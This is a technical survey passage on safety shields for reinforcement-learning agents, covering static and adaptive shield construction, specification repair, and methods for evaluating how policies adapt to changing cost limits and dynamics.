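An agent that learns about a new constraint from its own violations must break the constraint before it can adapt. A shield checks each action before the agent takes it, and its guarantee depends only on a model of each action's possible outcomes, not on what the policy has learned. Most shields enforce one requirement that the designer fixed beforehand, but several research groups have built shields that can change while the agent is running.

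### Computing a static shield

A shield has to block both actions that break the rule immediately and actions that lead to an infeasible state, from which a violation is certain. For example, suppose a robot is in a corridor with a wall at the end, and it must never hit the wall. Its state consists of its speed, from 0 to 3 cells per step, and the number of free cells ahead. At each step it can brake by 1, hold its speed or accelerate by 1, then it moves forward by its new speed.

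The designer works backwards. The calculation starts with all states in which the robot hasn't hit the wall. Each round removes the states from which every action leads out of the remaining set, and the calculation stops when a round removes nothing:

| Speed | 0 free cells | 1 free cell | 2 free cells | 3 free cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
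| 2 | Removed in round 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 3 | Removed in round 1 | Removed in round 1 | Removed in round 2 | Safe |

At speed 3 with two free cells, the robot can avoid the wall in the next step by braking, so the first round keeps this state. But braking leads to speed 2 with no free cells, a state the first round removed. The second round therefore removes the speed 3 state too, and a third round changes nothing.

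The shield allows an action only if it leads to one of the remaining states. At speed 2 with three free cells, the robot may brake or hold its speed. Accelerating would take it to speed 3 with no free cells, so the shield replaces that action.

If an action can have several outcomes, all of them must be in the safe set. Suppose a slippery floor may carry the robot one cell further in any step where it moves. The robot then needs two free cells instead of one at speed 2, and five instead of three at speed 3.

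A shield built this way overrides an action only if that action could lead out of the safe set. For robots with continuous positions and speeds, designers divide the states into small cells and assume the worst outcome within each cell. This keeps the guarantee, but the shield may forbid some safe actions. With smaller cells, the shield forbids fewer safe actions but takes longer to compute.

### Combining shields at run time

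When the requirement changes, the designer could recompute the shield from scratch, but the agent would have no valid shield in the meantime. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) split the requirement into atomic parts, such as "stay out of this cell", in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*. They compute a shield for each part in advance and combine the relevant shields once the agent knows which parts apply. For ten parts, this takes ten calculations instead of the 1,024 (2¹⁰) needed to compute a separate shield for every combination.

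The obvious way to combine shields is to intersect them, allowing an action only if every relevant shield allows it, but intersection alone can fail. Suppose the corridor ends in a fork instead of a wall. The robot can turn left or right at any speed, and either branch may be closed. If only one branch is closed, the robot can approach the fork at any speed and take the other branch.

When both branches close, a robot at speed 3 with one free cell reaches the fork in the next step even if it brakes. One shield allows only right turns and the other only left turns, so no action satisfies both. At speed 3 with two free cells, both shields still allow braking, but braking leads to speed 2 with no free cells, where the robot again has no allowed action. Restricting the robot to actions that both shields allow can therefore still lead it to a state where it has no allowed action.

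Corsi and colleagues' algorithm removes these dead ends. It deletes every state with no allowed action, then every action that could lead to a deleted state, and repeats until nothing changes. In the corridor, this leaves exactly the safe states in the table. They prove that the result is always the least restrictive shield for the combined requirement, the same one that a calculation from scratch would produce. The algorithm is faster than calculating from scratch because it starts with only the actions that all the atomic shields allow.

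The method was tested on a simulated robot that steers like a simple car among obstacles it discovers on the way. The shield monitors a square area around the robot, and avoiding each cell of that area is one atomic requirement. At the coarsest resolution the area has 400 cells, so the method computes 400 shields. Computing a separate shield for every combination of cells would require 2⁴⁰⁰.

Preparing the shields took about 3 minutes at the coarsest resolution and 19 minutes at the finest. Over 70 random navigation problems at each resolution, adapting the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, up to five times faster than recomputing it. The robot had no safety failures, but the proof already implies this, so the experiments are mainly useful for measuring speed. The simulated robot chooses a new action every 0.1 seconds, so in the slower cases the calculation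 could not keep up with a robot moving in real time.

The guarantee requires a correct model of the robot's motion, including a bound on disturbances. In the experiments, the robot moved 0.04 units per step at top speed, and a disturbance could shift it by at most 0.01 units in each direction per step. A stronger disturbance could push the robot out of the safe set.

### Handing over from one shield to the next

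Even a perfect shield for the new requirement fails if the agent is already in a state from which it cannot meet that requirement. For example, a robot at speed 3 will crash if a barrier drops two cells in front of it. Each shield must therefore keep the agent in states from which the next shield can take over, even though the next requirement is not yet known.

Corsi and colleagues solve this for a robot with limited vision by treating everything outside the visible area as an obstacle. The shield adds an artificial fence around the area and allows only actions after which the robot could stay inside the fence forever, so the robot can avoid whatever lies beyond it.

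The fence alone doesn't guarantee a smooth handover, because the visible area moves with the robot. Suppose the robot needs the whole visible area to turn around. After it moves one step to the right, a new obstacle comes into view on that side, while some free ground on the left drops out of view and counts as unsafe. The new shield may then contain no safe manoeuvre, although one exists on ground the robot has already seen. If so, the system keeps using the old shield, with its old map, until it finds a new shield that covers the robot's current state.

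Corsi and colleagues prove that the robot never collides under this scheme and always has an allowed action, provided that it starts in a state the first shield covers and that all obstacles are stationary. Because the obstacles must be stationary, the proof covers a robot that discovers obstacles that were already there, but not a barrier that drops inside the visible area or an operator who closes the lane the robot is in. In those cases, the old shield would keep enforcing a rule that no longer describes what is safe.

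Treating unseen ground as unsafe also slows the robot. In the corridor example, a robot that always sees three free cells can cruise at speed 2. To cruise at speed 3, it would have to see six, because after moving three cells it still needs three more to stop.

### Shields that loosen as the agent learns

Handover is easier when the agent gains knowledge than when the rule changes. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) start with a cautious shield and relax it as measurements narrow down the unknown quantities. An expert writes the shield in a special programming language and proves in advance that it is safe for every value those quantities might have.

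One of their examples is a train that must stop before a certain point on the track. The train can command an acceleration u, where the strongest braking command is −B, but its actual acceleration is θu + φ. The numbers θ and φ are unknown and might reflect worn brakes or a headwind. The shield uses a lower bound θ_low and an upper bound φ_up, which guarantee a braking rate of

θ_low B − φ_up

Suppose B is 1 metre per second squared, and the agent initially knows only that θ is at least 0.6 and φ at most 0.1. The guaranteed braking rate is 0.5, so a train travelling at 20 metres per second needs 400 metres to stop. If measurements later raise the bound on θ to 0.85 and lower the bound on φ to 0.05, the guaranteed rate becomes 0.8 and the stopping distance 250 metres. The shield can then let the train brake later.

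The system estimates θ by comparing pairs of measurements. If two commands differ by 0.5 and the accelerations they produce differ by 0.45, θ is about 0.9. The constant φ cancels out, and combining many pairs reduces the effect of noise. The resulting bounds hold with high probability, so the overall guarantee is also probabilistic.

The language requires that tighter bounds can only enlarge the set of safe states, so the handover problem doesn't arise when the agent learns more. But this works only while the true values stay the same. If the brakes wear further after the agent has measured them, the lower bound on θ may no longer be true, and the shield may let the train go too fast.

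Feng and colleagues' method can handle some variation if the expert knows how fast a quantity can change. In another version of the example, the slope of the track varies with position and adds an unknown acceleration, which changes by at most k per metre. If this acceleration is known to be at most 0.02 here, and k is 0.001, 100 metres further on it can be at most 0.12. The shield loosens the bound in this way as the train moves, until a new measurement tightens it again. The same approach might cover gradual brake wear, if someone could specify how fast the brakes can deteriorate.

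The proof also assumes that the equation for the train's motion has the right form and that the measurement noise follows a known distribution. An expert has to supply the form of the equation and the noise distribution.

### When the dynamics change and nobody has a formula

Some robots are too complicated for an expert to write down how a hidden change affects them. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) learn the effect from data in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*. In their simulations, gravity, friction, mass, inertia and damping vary between episodes, and the agent can't observe them.

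A function encoder predicts the robot's next state as a weighted sum of neural networks:

predicted next state = b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a)

The networks g₁ to g_k are trained in advance and stay fixed. During operation, the system uses least squares to quickly find the weights b₁ to b_k that best fit the recent transitions. These weights describe the current dynamics, and both the policy and the shield receive them. Many context encoders give the policy a similar vector, but these weights also produce the predictions the shield needs.

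When the robot is close enough to a hazard for the next step to be dangerous, the shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts where each would lead. It then gives each action a safety score:

predicted safety margin − 2LΓ

The safety margin might be the distance to the nearest hazard minus the distance the robot must keep. Γ is an allowance for prediction error. The system sets it by conformal calibration and adjusts it as it observes new errors. L is the most the margin can change per unit of error, and the factor of 2 covers errors about both the robot and its surroundings. With L = 1 and a predicted margin of 0.3, an action passes if Γ is 0.05 but fails if Γ is 0.2. The robot therefore becomes more cautious when its predictions get worse.

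The shield chooses at random among the actions with the highest positive scores. If no score is positive, it takes the action with the highest score, even though that action may be unsafe.

Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run average cost per step is at most

δ + ε(1 − δ)

Here δ is the probability that a prediction error exceeds Γ, and ε accounts for steps on which the shield finds no safe action. The experiments use δ = 2%. With that value, the bound permits 20 unsafe steps in every 1,000 even if ε is 0, and 118 if ε is 10%. Nobody knows ε in advance, and the method does little to keep it small. The shield usually looks only one or two steps ahead, so unlike a static shield, it may let the robot enter an infeasible state.

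The experiments covered two types of robot on four tasks, with three training runs per method. The hardest tests had more obstacles and hidden quantities outside the training range. The shielded method had to infer the hidden quantities, but it still achieved a better combination of reward and safety overall than six existing safe learning methods that received the true values. Constrained policy optimization and Sauté also kept cost low, but they gave up much of the reward.

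The full method also penalises the policy during training for actions in regions of high expected cost. The shield alone reduced violations, but by less than the shield and penalty together. With the full method, episodes took 5% to 45% longer, and the robot was near enough to a hazard to trigger the shield's checks in 7% to 29% of steps.

The networks learned from 1,000 recorded episodes. If a deployed robot meets conditions that differ greatly from those recordings, there may be no choice of weights that predicts its motion well. Conformal calibration will eventually detect the larger errors, but only after they have occurred.

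### Repairing a rule that no action can satisfy

A change can make the requirements contradict each other, and the shield then needs a way to choose which one to relax. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem using specifications written in a formal logic called GR(1). Each specification consists of assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the controller must provide as long as the assumptions hold.

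Their first example is a mine pump that must run when the water is high, to prevent flooding, and stay off when there is methane, to prevent an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both guarantees, and an ordinary shield's behaviour is undefined.

Their system watches for violations of the assumptions. When it finds one, it pauses the agent and repairs the specification:

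1. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they are consistent with what happened.
2. A second program checks whether a controller can still provide all the guarantees.
3. If not, the learning program weakens the guarantees as well.
4. The system computes a new shield from the repaired specification.

For the mine, the repaired rule requires the pump to run when the water is high and there is no methane. People can read the new rule and see what the system no longer guarantees.

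The specification also contains a liveness requirement, meaning that something good must keep happening. In this case, high water must always clear eventually, which is impossible if methane can stay forever. The specification therefore needs the added assumption that periods without methane keep recurring, each long enough to pump out the water. An ordinary shield might rely on such an assumption without anyone noticing.

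They trained agents under the original conditions and then tested them in a mine where methane and high water could coincide, ten times per method. DQN is the learning algorithm inside both shields:

| Controller | Reward in deployment | Met the repaired rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller for the original rules | −821 | 0% |
| Fixed controller for the repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% |
| DQN with a static shield | −747 | 0% |
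| DQN with the adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | −691 | 1% |

The adaptive shield was the only learning method that met the repaired rules, and it earned much more reward than the fixed controller that also met them. But under these rules, the water in the mine can stay high during a methane leak without counting as a failure.

In the second example, a submarine in the Atari game Seaquest must never run out of oxygen and should reach divers at various depths. During testing, oxygen began to fall twice as fast once it reached a certain level. The adaptive shield dropped some of the depth goals and satisfied the oxygen rule in every episode, while the static shields almost always failed. Agents trained with constrained policy optimization and PPO-Lagrangian never ran out of oxygen either, but they were so cautious that their average rewards were about 20. The adaptive shield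 averaged 59, and a shield that had the repaired rules from the start averaged 76.

Georgescu and colleagues prove that a repaired specification is always achievable from the agent's current state and that the repair never makes any rule stricter. This avoids the handover problem by lowering the requirement to something the agent can still meet, which is reasonable when no action could have satisfied the original rules. However, the proof doesn't show whether the repair weakens the guarantee that people care about least. Someone has to rank the harms in advance, for example by deciding that an explosion is worse than a flood, or review the repair before it takes effect.

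Another limitation is that the agent has to pause while the program finds a repair, which is possible in a video game but not for a car on a motorway. The researchers acknowledge that repairs could become slow for large specifications or frequent changes. The method also needs the world described as a finite set of discrete facts, which is hard to do for many physical systems.

### Deadlines and moving targets

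Other requirements specify when the agent must do something as well as what it must avoid. For example, a drone may have to return every few minutes to a charging station on a moving truck. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, enforce such rules throughout training. The rule stays the same while the place the agent must reach keeps changing.

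Their shield calculates how much time the drone has to spare if the target moves away as fast as it can:

spare time = time left − (distance + target's top speed × time left) / (drone's top speed − strongest disturbance)

Suppose the truck is 60 metres away and can travel at 1 metre per second. The drone has 30 seconds left to reach it and can fly at 5 metres per second, but wind can slow it to 4. In the worst case, the truck moves 30 metres further away and the drone must cover 90 metres at 4 metres per second. This takes 22.5 seconds, leaving 7.5 seconds to spare. When there is plenty of spare time, the shield leaves the policy's actions unchanged. As the spare time runs out, the shield adds the smallest correction to the drone's motion that keeps the deadline within reach. If there are several targets, the shield first finds an order in which the drone can visit all of them in time, then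 enforces the most urgent deadline.

In the first simulation, the agent had to visit one of two moving chargers at least every 90 steps, and it did so in 99.56% of training episodes. The second simulation added two randomly moving targets, each with its own time window, and the success rate fell to 95.2%. In most of the remaining episodes, the agent arrived late. In both simulations, the agent earned less reward than it did without the rule, because it had to leave the area where it collected reward.

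Yüksel and colleagues prove a limit on how late the agent can be. The limit depends on how much the shield has to relax its condition when the agent can't move fast enough, so an operator can't know it in advance. The calculation also assumes that the agent can immediately move in any direction, and that its top speed, the targets' top speeds and the strongest disturbance are all known. A car would need a more complicated formula because it has to turn before it can drive back.

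*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) allows new tasks to arrive while the agent is running. Its shield sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero and gradually raises the probability of actions that lead to a required goal. Suppose a robot's policy turns towards its charger at a junction with probability 0.05. Each time the robot passes without turning, the shield adds γ to the weight of turning. With γ = 0.1, that weight is 1.05 after ten passes, compared with 0.95 for all other actions together, so the robot turns with probability 0.525. Once the probability of any other action falls below a set threshold, the shield removes that action, so the robot is eventually certain to turn.

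The operator can change γ at any time, for example by raising it when the battery is low. A small γ interferes less with the policy, and the loss of discounted reward can provably be made as small as desired if the robot can achieve its tasks from every state. But with a small γ, the robot may take a long time to visit the charger.

To add a task, the system combines the conditions for the old and new tasks without starting again. The guarantee continues to hold only if the robot can still achieve all the tasks together from its current state, which is the handover condition again. Anand and colleagues point out that robots can often retrace their path, so a new place to visit rarely causes trouble. This doesn't help with a new prohibition, because the robot may already be somewhere it is no longer allowed to be. The method requires a correct model of which outcomes each action can have,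 but not of how likely they are.

### Overriding a policy that does not know the rule

A shield can keep an agent safe without ensuring that it completes its task. Suppose a robot has learned to turn right at a fork, and the right branch closes. The policy keeps selecting a right turn, and the shield keeps replacing it. Corsi and colleagues' shield substitutes the allowed action closest to the one the policy selected. If that action is stopping, the robot may stay at the fork forever.

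Their simulated robot sometimes got stuck, even though its policy had the complete map, which included more obstacles than the shield took into account. But the policy had not been trained with the shield, and the map did not show the artificial fences. Corsi and colleagues describe choosing the best replacement action as an open problem.

One remedy is to use the shield during training, so that the policy learns what happens when it proposes a forbidden action. But *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that abrupt overrides can disrupt learning. If the shield replaces ten different unsafe proposals with the same safe action, all ten have the same result, and the critic can't learn which was closest to acceptable. The executed action also no longer depends on the policy, so the training algorithm can't calculate how to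 improve the policy.

An experiment with a cart that balances a pole demonstrated the problem. The fallback controller always steered the cart to the centre, while the policy had to hold it either at the centre or 10 or 20 centimetres away. With hard overrides and an off-centre target, the number of overrides fell at first but stopped falling after about 20,000 steps. At the same time, the critic's errors rose sharply.

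Their alternative, AutoSafe, blends the two actions:

executed action = (1 − λ) × policy's action + λ × safe action

The weight λ is 0 well inside the safe region and rises smoothly to 1 at its edge. The policy also learns how sharply λ should rise. Halfway to the edge, λ is 0.38 with a sharpness of 1 and 0.08 with a sharpness of 5. Random exploration shrinks as λ rises, so the agent experiments less where mistakes are dangerous. Training can still improve the policy near the edge because the executed action depends on the policy until λ reaches 1.

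The table compares AutoSafe with a shield that switches abruptly to the same kind of fallback controller. It gives the average return over five runs, with the number of violations in brackets:

| Task | Abrupt switching | AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 385 (0) | 478 (0) |
| Controlling blood glucose | −124 (0) | −131 (0) |
| Flying a quadrotor to a goal | 18 (50) | 741 (0) |
| Walking on uneven ground | 1,881 (0.2) | 2,015 (0) |

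The advantage was very large on the quadrotor but small compared with the variation between runs on the walking task. Abrupt switching did slightly better at controlling glucose. AutoSafe also trained a controller on a real cart and pole in three runs, with a small onboard computer choosing actions 50 times per second.

Blending two safe actions can produce an unsafe one. If the policy steers left around an obstacle and the fallback controller steers right, the average goes straight into it. AutoSafe therefore still switches completely to the safe action when its monitor detects an imminent violation. The guarantee depends on this switch, the certified fallback controller and the model they both rely on.

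The main experiments used fixed constraints. In further experiments with the cart and the quadrotor, Cao and colleagues report that AutoSafe also learned safely around moving obstacles by adapting the certified region as they moved. They still list changing constraints as a limitation, because the fallback controller or the safe region may need to change.

Training with a shield can also hurt the policy when the rules later change, because the policy adapts to that shield and what it learned can be misleading under a new rule. In Seaquest, the agent with the adaptive shield earned 225 in training but only 59 after the oxygen rule changed, partly because the game had become harder and partly because its skills transferred poorly. A designer could vary the rule during training and give the policy the current rule as an input, so that the policy proposes suitable actions and the shield rarely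 has to intervene. Kwon and colleagues do this for changed dynamics by giving the policy and the shield the same description of the current conditions.

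## Testing whether a policy adapts safely

A designer who gives a policy the current safety limit as an input still has to check that the policy uses it. Researchers usually train the policy at a few limits, test it over a wider range, and report its average reward and constraint violation. These averages can look good even if the policy behaves the same way at every limit or often has dangerous episodes.

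### The usual protocol

Yao and colleagues trained CCPO at limits of 20, 40 and 60 and tested it at thirteen limits from 10 to 70. For each test episode, they calculated

violation = max(0, cost of the episode − limit)

and then averaged over episodes, limits and training runs. They also gave separate averages for the ten limits not used in training.

Those ten limits combine two tests. Six lie between training limits, so the policy has to interpolate. The other four (10, 15, 65 and 70) lie outside the trained range, so it has to extrapolate, which is riskier at 10 and 15, the strictest limits. Suppose a policy's cost equals the limit from 20 to 60, but the policy treats every lower limit as 20 and every higher one as 60. Its cost exceeds the limit of 10 by 10 and the limit of 15 by 5. At 65 and 70, it stays within the limit and only gives up some reward.

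This policy's average violation is 1.5 over the ten new limits and about 1.2 over all thirteen. Both averages look small, even though the policy's cost at the strictest limit is twice what the operator allowed. CCPO's average was higher than 1.2 on two of its five tasks, so the average alone could not rule out a similar failure on those tasks. Yao and colleagues also plotted cost against the limit for each task, which shows where the violations occur. Separate averages for limits below, within and above the trained range would show this in a table too.

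Some policies that learn offline, from a fixed set of recorded data, take both a target reward and a cost limit as inputs. *GAS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an operator may ask for a combination of high reward and low cost that no policy can achieve, which often hurts performance. Researchers testing such a policy should vary both inputs and report how they chose the reward targets. If they tried several targets at each limit and kept the best result, an operator who can't do the same may get worse results.

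### How averages mislead

Suppose the limit is 20, and a policy's episodes have a cost of 0 or 40 equally often. Its average cost is 20, so it satisfies a constraint on expected cost, and the violation calculated from that average is 0. But half its episodes exceed the limit by 20, so the average violation per episode is 10. The results differ because averaging the costs before comparing them with the limit lets safe episodes cancel unsafe ones.

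Calculating the violation for each episode solves that problem but doesn't show whether the policy adapts. A policy that always has a cost of 10 has no violation at any limit from 10 to 70, even if it ignores the limit completely. The table compares four imaginary policies over the same thirteen limits:

| Policy | Violation based on average cost | Average violation per episode | Episodes above the limit | Average cost at limits of 10 and 70 |
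|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always costs 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 10 and 10 |
| Always costs 40 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 46% | 40 and 40 |
| Costs exactly the limit | 0 | 0 | 0% | 10 and 70 |
| Costs 0 or twice the limit, equally often | 0 | 20 | 50% | 10 and 70 |

Only the third policy is both safe and adaptive. Readers can't tell it apart from the first policy using the violation columns, or from the last policy using the average costs.

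Dividing cost by the limit can cause another error. Researchers often do this to compare tasks, so that a score above 1 means a violation. If a policy has a cost of 15 at a limit of 10 and a cost of 25 at a limit of 50, its scores are 1.5 and 0.5. Their average is 1, which looks like compliance even though the policy exceeded the stricter limit by 50%. Guan and colleagues averaged scaled costs over six robot environments, which could hide a violation in the same way.

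### Failure rates and the worst episodes

The failure rate, the share of episodes that exceed the limit, is the most direct measure for an almost-sure constraint, but it doesn't show how large the failures are. Suppose two policies exceed a cost limit of 20 in 5% of episodes, one by 1 unit and the other by 100. Their failure rates are the same, but the average cost of their worst 5% of episodes is 21 for the first and 120 for the second. This average is a form of conditional value at risk, a standard measure of bad outcomes in finance.

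Large failures are a realistic concern. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* notes that a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to get into further trouble, so a few episodes have very high costs. A method that underestimates those costs can produce a policy that exceeds the cost limit even though the learned cost model predicts that it will stay within it.

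Measuring rare failures takes many episodes. If 50 test episodes contain no violation, the true failure rate could still be about 6%, and the worst 5% of 50 episodes is only two or three episodes. Running more episodes with the same trained policy takes little compute in simulation, but it doesn't measure how much the result varies between training runs.

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how much results vary between training runs using *CRAX*, a set of eight simulated safety tasks. The tasks run on graphics processors, which made it practical to train each of eight methods 20 times on every task. With two runs, the 95% confidence interval extended about 90% above and below the average. With three runs it extended 40%, and with five, 22%. On two of the tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three happened to give similar results. Many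 experiments on changing constraints use three to five runs, so small differences between their methods may be due to chance.

### Comparing with policies trained for each limit

A plot of average cost against the limit shows whether the policy responds to changes in the limit, but the average cost need not always equal the limit. Once the limit is too loose to restrict the best policy, the curve should be flat. A policy under an almost-sure constraint may also need to keep its average cost well below the limit.

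We can check whether the policy is too cautious by comparing its reward at each limit with that of a policy trained for that limit alone. In the earlier example with one fast/slow choice, a policy that goes fast a quarter of the time satisfies average limits of 1, 2 and 3. It always earns 5.5, while policies trained for those limits earn 5.5, 7 and 8.5. The violation is zero at all three limits, but the reward gap of 0, 1.5 and 3 shows that the policy doesn't adapt.

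Tomilin and colleagues provide reference results of this kind for PPO-Lagrangian at limits of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than loosening it to 35 increased it. Excess caution therefore loses more reward under strict limits, and an average over all limits would obscure this difference.

Their main comparison also shows why safety and reward have to be judged together. Across 24 combinations of task and difficulty, PPO-Lagrangian met the limit in 96%, more often than any other method, but it had the highest reward of any safe method in only two. P3O, which uses a growing penalty instead of a multiplier, met the limit in 71% and had the highest reward of any safe method in eight. In a smaller test on two tasks with a cost limit of 25, a Lagrangian version of SAC ended with costs of 5.4 and 0.4, while PPO-Lagrangian used most of the limit and earned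 more reward.

The comparison is only fair if the researchers tune the reference policies as carefully as their own method. On CRAX's block-pushing task, lowering one setting, the limit on how far each PPO update could move the policy, raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which was enough to overtake the method that had been leading. Girstl and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned their own method but ran most of its competitors with default settings.

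### What the standard benchmarks measure

*Safety-Gymnasium* contains two groups of tasks that researchers often use for these comparisons. In the running tasks, a robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost of 1 for each step above a speed threshold. In the navigation tasks, it incurs a cost of 1 for each collision:

- In Goal, the robot travels to a target among hazards and fragile vases.
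- In Push, it has to push a box to the target.
- In Button, it has to press the correct button while avoiding the other buttons and some moving obstacles.

Episodes in the navigation tasks last 1,000 steps, and a new target appears whenever the robot completes the task.

Bullet-Safety-Gym is a variant of Safety Gym built on a different physics simulator. It has more robots and tasks than the original, according to *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022). Yao and colleagues tested CCPO on its Circle and Run tasks. For offline learning, researchers use recorded datasets such as DSRL. An offline policy can learn only from the recorded behaviour, so a test at a strict limit also depends on whether the dataset contains enough cautious episodes.

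The researcher chooses the limit on total cost in these tasks, so it is easy to test a policy at several limits. Testing a changed rule takes more work, because the definition of cost and the dynamics normally stay the same, even when obstacles move. CRAX is a convenient starting point because its three difficulty levels use different speed thresholds for the ant robot (2.62, 1.97 and 1.31 metres per second) but keep the limit on total cost at 25. A researcher could train a policy at one threshold and test it at another.

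The same limit can also represent different amounts of danger. In Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks, a cost of 25 means 25 collisions. In one CRAX task, a humanoid must duck under a low ceiling, and the cost of each step grows with how far it rises above the permitted height, so a total of 25 could come from many slight violations or fewer large ones.

### Choosing limits that make a difference

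*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* normally uses higher limits for harder Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a shared limit of 5 for the three running tasks. It also reports what happened when every task had a limit of 20. These are the average rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, which trained with the true costs:

| Task | Usual limit | Reward at the usual limit | Reward at a limit of 20 |
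|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 |
| Walker | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 1.81 |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 | 2.62 |

PPO-Lagrangian's reward fell by 62% on Push and 71% on Button, a severe loss that still left some useful behaviour. The methods also still differed in safety under this limit. One that learned its cost function from a standard preference model averaged costs of 28 on Push and 26 on Button, while PPO-Lagrangian stayed just below 20 on both. The paper therefore overstates the result a little when it describes the rewards on these tasks as near zero and concludes that the methods became indistinguishable.

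The running tasks had the opposite problem. Quadrupling the limit raised the reward by at most about 7%. On the walker, the average cost rose from 4.9 to 19.5 and the reward hardly changed. A policy that ignored the limit and always had a cost of 5 would earn almost as much reward there, so comparing rewards wouldn't show that it had failed to adapt.

In the most extreme case, the limit has no effect. On two of CRAX's easiest tasks, even PPO trained without a constraint ended with a cost below the limit of 25, so a policy could pass a test at that limit without having learned anything about safety.

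Before testing adaptation, researchers can find a useful range of limits for each task. Training without a constraint shows the cost above which a limit has no effect, and training for the lowest possible cost shows roughly where the task becomes impossible. Several test limits should lie between those two points, with more of them where reward changes quickly. Using the same limits for every task is still useful if an operator has the same allowance for each one, but researchers should then note which limits were too loose or too strict to be informative.

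### When the cost function changes

Changing the cost function also changes how much reward is available, so comparing rewards before and after the change can be misleading. If a new obstacle forces a detour, even a perfect policy may earn less. If an obstacle disappears, a policy that adapts poorly may still earn more than before.

Girstl and colleagues propose measuring the safe goal rate, the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal without exceeding any limit. This rate doesn't depend directly on the length of the safe route. An agent that stands still scores zero, as does one that reaches the goal by driving through hazards. However, exceeding a limit by 1 counts as the same failure as exceeding it by 100. The researchers see this insensitivity to extreme values as an advantage, but those values matter for safety, so the safe goal rate needs to be reported with a measure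 of the worst episodes.

The rate can also change because the task became harder. Girstl and colleagues accept that such comparisons are difficult and show the agent's routes in the main text. They first trained the agent to go around a diamond-shaped hazard, then tried two new layouts. One replaced the diamond with a large square. The other swapped safe and unsafe ground, apart from small connections to the start and the goal, so the agent had to walk through areas it had learned to avoid.

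The swapped layout is a strong test because the old behaviour is certain to fail. If a new hazard appeared away from the agent's old route, the agent could pass without adapting. In both layouts, the agent adapted quickly after retraining only the parts that predict reward and cost. The changes came between training phases, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent could respond safely to a change during an episode.

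### Changing the limit during an episode

Averages over whole episodes are too coarse for a limit that moves while the agent is running, because the violations may all occur just after the change. In a simulator, a more informative test could work like this:

1. Run the policy at the old limit, and pick the moment of the change at random so that the policy can't learn when to expect it.
2. Save the complete state of the simulation at that moment, including the cost incurred so far.
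3. Continue from the saved state with several new limits, some stricter and some looser, and once with no change for comparison.
4. From the same state, run the safest policy available to check whether each new limit can still be met.
5. Record cost, reward and any shield interventions at every step after the change.

Researchers also need to report whether the new limit counts the cost incurred before the change, since this can decide whether the agent is able to comply. Averaging results over feasible and infeasible changes would make the average depend mainly on how many infeasible changes the researcher included. The check in step 4 can show that a limit is feasible but not that it is infeasible, because a better policy might comply where the safe policy fails.

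Saved states also help separate preparation from reaction. A cautious policy will usually have more of its budget left when the limit drops, so it may comply without reacting. Starting every policy from the same saved states measures how well each one reacts, while letting each policy reach the change in its own way measures preparation and reaction together.

The test should also loosen the limit. After a loosening, the measure of success is how soon the policy starts to earn more reward.

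Gradual changes need a separate test. Coursey and colleagues chose abrupt, substantial changes because they consider them more challenging, though they acknowledge that real changes can be gradual and subtle. A policy that has to infer the change may detect a sudden one more easily, even if it is harder to handle.

### Measuring the transition

For a requirement that applies at every step, recovery time is the number of steps until the agent complies and keeps complying for a stated period. Part of that time may be unavoidable. Suppose a speed limit drops without warning from 20 to 10 metres per second, and the car can brake at 10 metres per second squared. Even with perfect braking, the car is above the new limit for one second and travels 5 metres further than it would have at that limit. A policy that starts braking 0.4 seconds late takes 1.4 seconds and travels 9 metres further, so its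 slow reaction accounts for only 0.4 seconds and 4 metres.

Recovery time isn't a useful measure when the limit is on total cost, because an agent that has exceeded such a limit can't get back below it. The useful measures are the final excess and the cost the agent incurred after the change. Tomilin and colleagues use a similar measure for training, the average excess as a fraction of the limit. On a task with a running humanoid, three of the four methods they compared this way exceeded the limit during training, although all four met it at the end. Calculating the same average from the change onward would show violations that don't appear in the final result.

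How often a shield intervenes matters because a shield can make a policy that ignores the change look safe. If the shield replaces 2% of actions before the change and 60% a thousand steps after it, the system may comply with the new constraint, but the policy hasn't adapted. Running the same test in simulation with the shield off shows how the policy behaves on its own.

The disturbances also have to be repeatable, or one policy may face easier conditions than another. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) provides a benchmark that can apply the same simulated disturbances to different controllers. It can disturb the control inputs, state measurements, or physical properties such as mass. A researcher could use it to test a change of limit together with a change in dynamics.

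### What existing tests leave out

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* observes that earlier work on adapting to changing conditions often measures reward rather than safety during the transition. Tests that do measure safety use very different kinds of change:

| Test | What changes | When it changes | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Limit | Between episodes | Reward and violation |
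| Tomilin and colleagues | Limit | Between training runs | Reward and cost |
| Girstl and colleagues | Location of hazards | Between training phases | Safe goal rate and routes |
| Coursey and colleagues | Robot's limbs | Every million steps | Reward, cost and forgetting |
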